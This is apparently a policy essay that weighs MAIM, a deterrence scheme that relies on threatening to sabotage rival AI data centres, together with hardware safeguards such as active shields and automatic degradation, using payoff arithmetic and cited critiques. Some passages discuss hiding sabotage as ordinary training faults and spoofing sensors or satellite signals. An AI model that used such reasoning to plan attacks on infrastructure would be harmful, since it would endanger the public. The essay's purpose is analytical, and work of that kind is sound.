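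They want governments to keep this vulnerability by agreeing not to fortify their largest data centres. They also suggest building these data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that nobody bombs one that only runs consumer services.

MAIM would protect a country from a rival's future AI, not from weapons that already exist. Military command software also runs in data centres, and leaving those open to sabotage would recreate Schneider's problem, since an enemy could disable them at the start of a war. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that supporters of MAIM should build AI data centres away from critical military infrastructure. This would help, provided rivals could tell those data centres from the ones running military command software.

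### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

The threat may be too weak. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who point out that a government that stops its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage. It might as well try. Suppose a project costs 1 and success is worth 100 to the government. If sabotage stops the project with probability *q* and does no other harm, continuing pays as long as:

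(1 − *q*) × 100 > 1

Sabotage would therefore have to succeed more than 99 percent of the time to deter the project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives reasons to doubt that it could. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

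Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres also suggest that such attacks mainly delay work, since most customers resumed theirs elsewhere. A large training project would be harder to move because it needs so many chips in one place, so sabotage might delay it for longer. To do more than delay it, according to MIRI, governments would probably have to threaten broader punishment, which carries a much greater risk of war.

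Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government that refuses to stop, because sabotage buys time, forces the rival to spend money on protection and reveals its intentions. Their case for sabotage is reasonable, but they concede much of the critics' point, because a rival that carries on has not been deterred, even if sabotage slows it down.

Governments would also have to know when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest intervening when AI systems begin to do AI research entirely by themselves. MIRI objects that automation increases gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a project reaches that point. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the plan assumes. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that the plan uses the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections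 and needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a warning can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has tested the limit by shutting down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a breakthrough inside a data centre, unlike a national blackout, may not be obvious.

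Covert sabotage can also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps to hide an attack. Developers who mistake sabotage for a fault will miss the warning, while mistaking a fault for sabotage could lead to retaliation against a country that did nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, because the risk of disruption is enough to deter. That may be true of the first attack, but an escalation ladder works as communication only if the victim knows who is escalating.

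The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has limits. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is larger than:

(cost of attacking + (1 − π) × damage from retaliation) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them. If the attack costs 1 and retaliation does damage of 1,000, the prize must exceed about 9,000 to make attacking worthwhile when π is 10 percent, but only 112 when π is 90 percent. Most of the deterrence therefore comes from the prospect of retaliation. The paper assumes that the loser of a race to human-level AI could not retaliate at all. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM relies on acting before the race is over. MAIM would then depend on noticing the danger in time.

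Some countries may also be unable to sabotage a rival's project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that these countries might see few other ways to survive, which could make them more likely to start a war. The paper predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, because better chips and methods will keep changing what a project needs. Still, even a few years' delay would give researchers more time to make advanced AI safe.

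Delaney, who had earlier criticised the proposal with Peter Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then sabotage the project enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM happens. The result is sensitive to small changes in these guesses, rising to 51 percent if each is 80 percent and falling to about 13 percent if each is 50 percent.

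*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun.

### Safeguards that weaken a system on a signal

A government could limit what its AI can do instead of leaving its projects open to sabotage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building such limits into hardware, so that a country could assure others that its AI would not undermine their nuclear deterrents.

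In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider more drastic ways to persuade rivals that the United States wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Another is "automatic degradation", which locks or destroys some of a country's own important systems if that country strikes first. For example, a switch could cut the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

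An enemy could try to trick both mechanisms. To keep an active shield locked, it would have to hide its attack, perhaps by jamming the sensors or the messages that report it. To trigger automatic degradation, it would have to fake evidence of an American attack. Patell and Guest think forging a message with a valid digital signature may be harder than blocking one. With physical sensors such as radar or seismometers, creating a false alarm may be easier than completely hiding a real event.

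False alarms could be harmful even if no enemy causes them. A detector that gives one false alarm per 100,000 hours on average has about an 8 percent chance of cutting the power by mistake in any year. Requiring two different sensors to agree would reduce that risk and make forgery harder, but a government planning a real first strike would then have to block only one sensor to prevent the shutoff.

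The weapon's owner also has a reason to cheat, because it could unlock the weapon for a first strike by making an active shield detect an attack that never happened. Patell and Guest point out that each side would favour trigger conditions that it secretly knows how to fake. The secrecy problem would therefore reappear in negotiations over the safeguard.

A geographic limit on where a weapon can operate may be easier to agree on, because the weapon only has to work out where it is. Such a limit would suit long-range missiles better than cheap drones. If a drone relies on satellite navigation, a defender could spoof the signal and make the drone switch itself off. A long-range missile with good inertial sensors would be harder to fool.

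A human override could limit the harm from false alarms, but it would also let a government cancel its own punishment, making the promise less convincing. Patell and Guest argue that even an imperfect safeguard might reassure a rival enough to keep it from attacking first, if the rival doubts that AI could ever give the United States such an advantage or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries.
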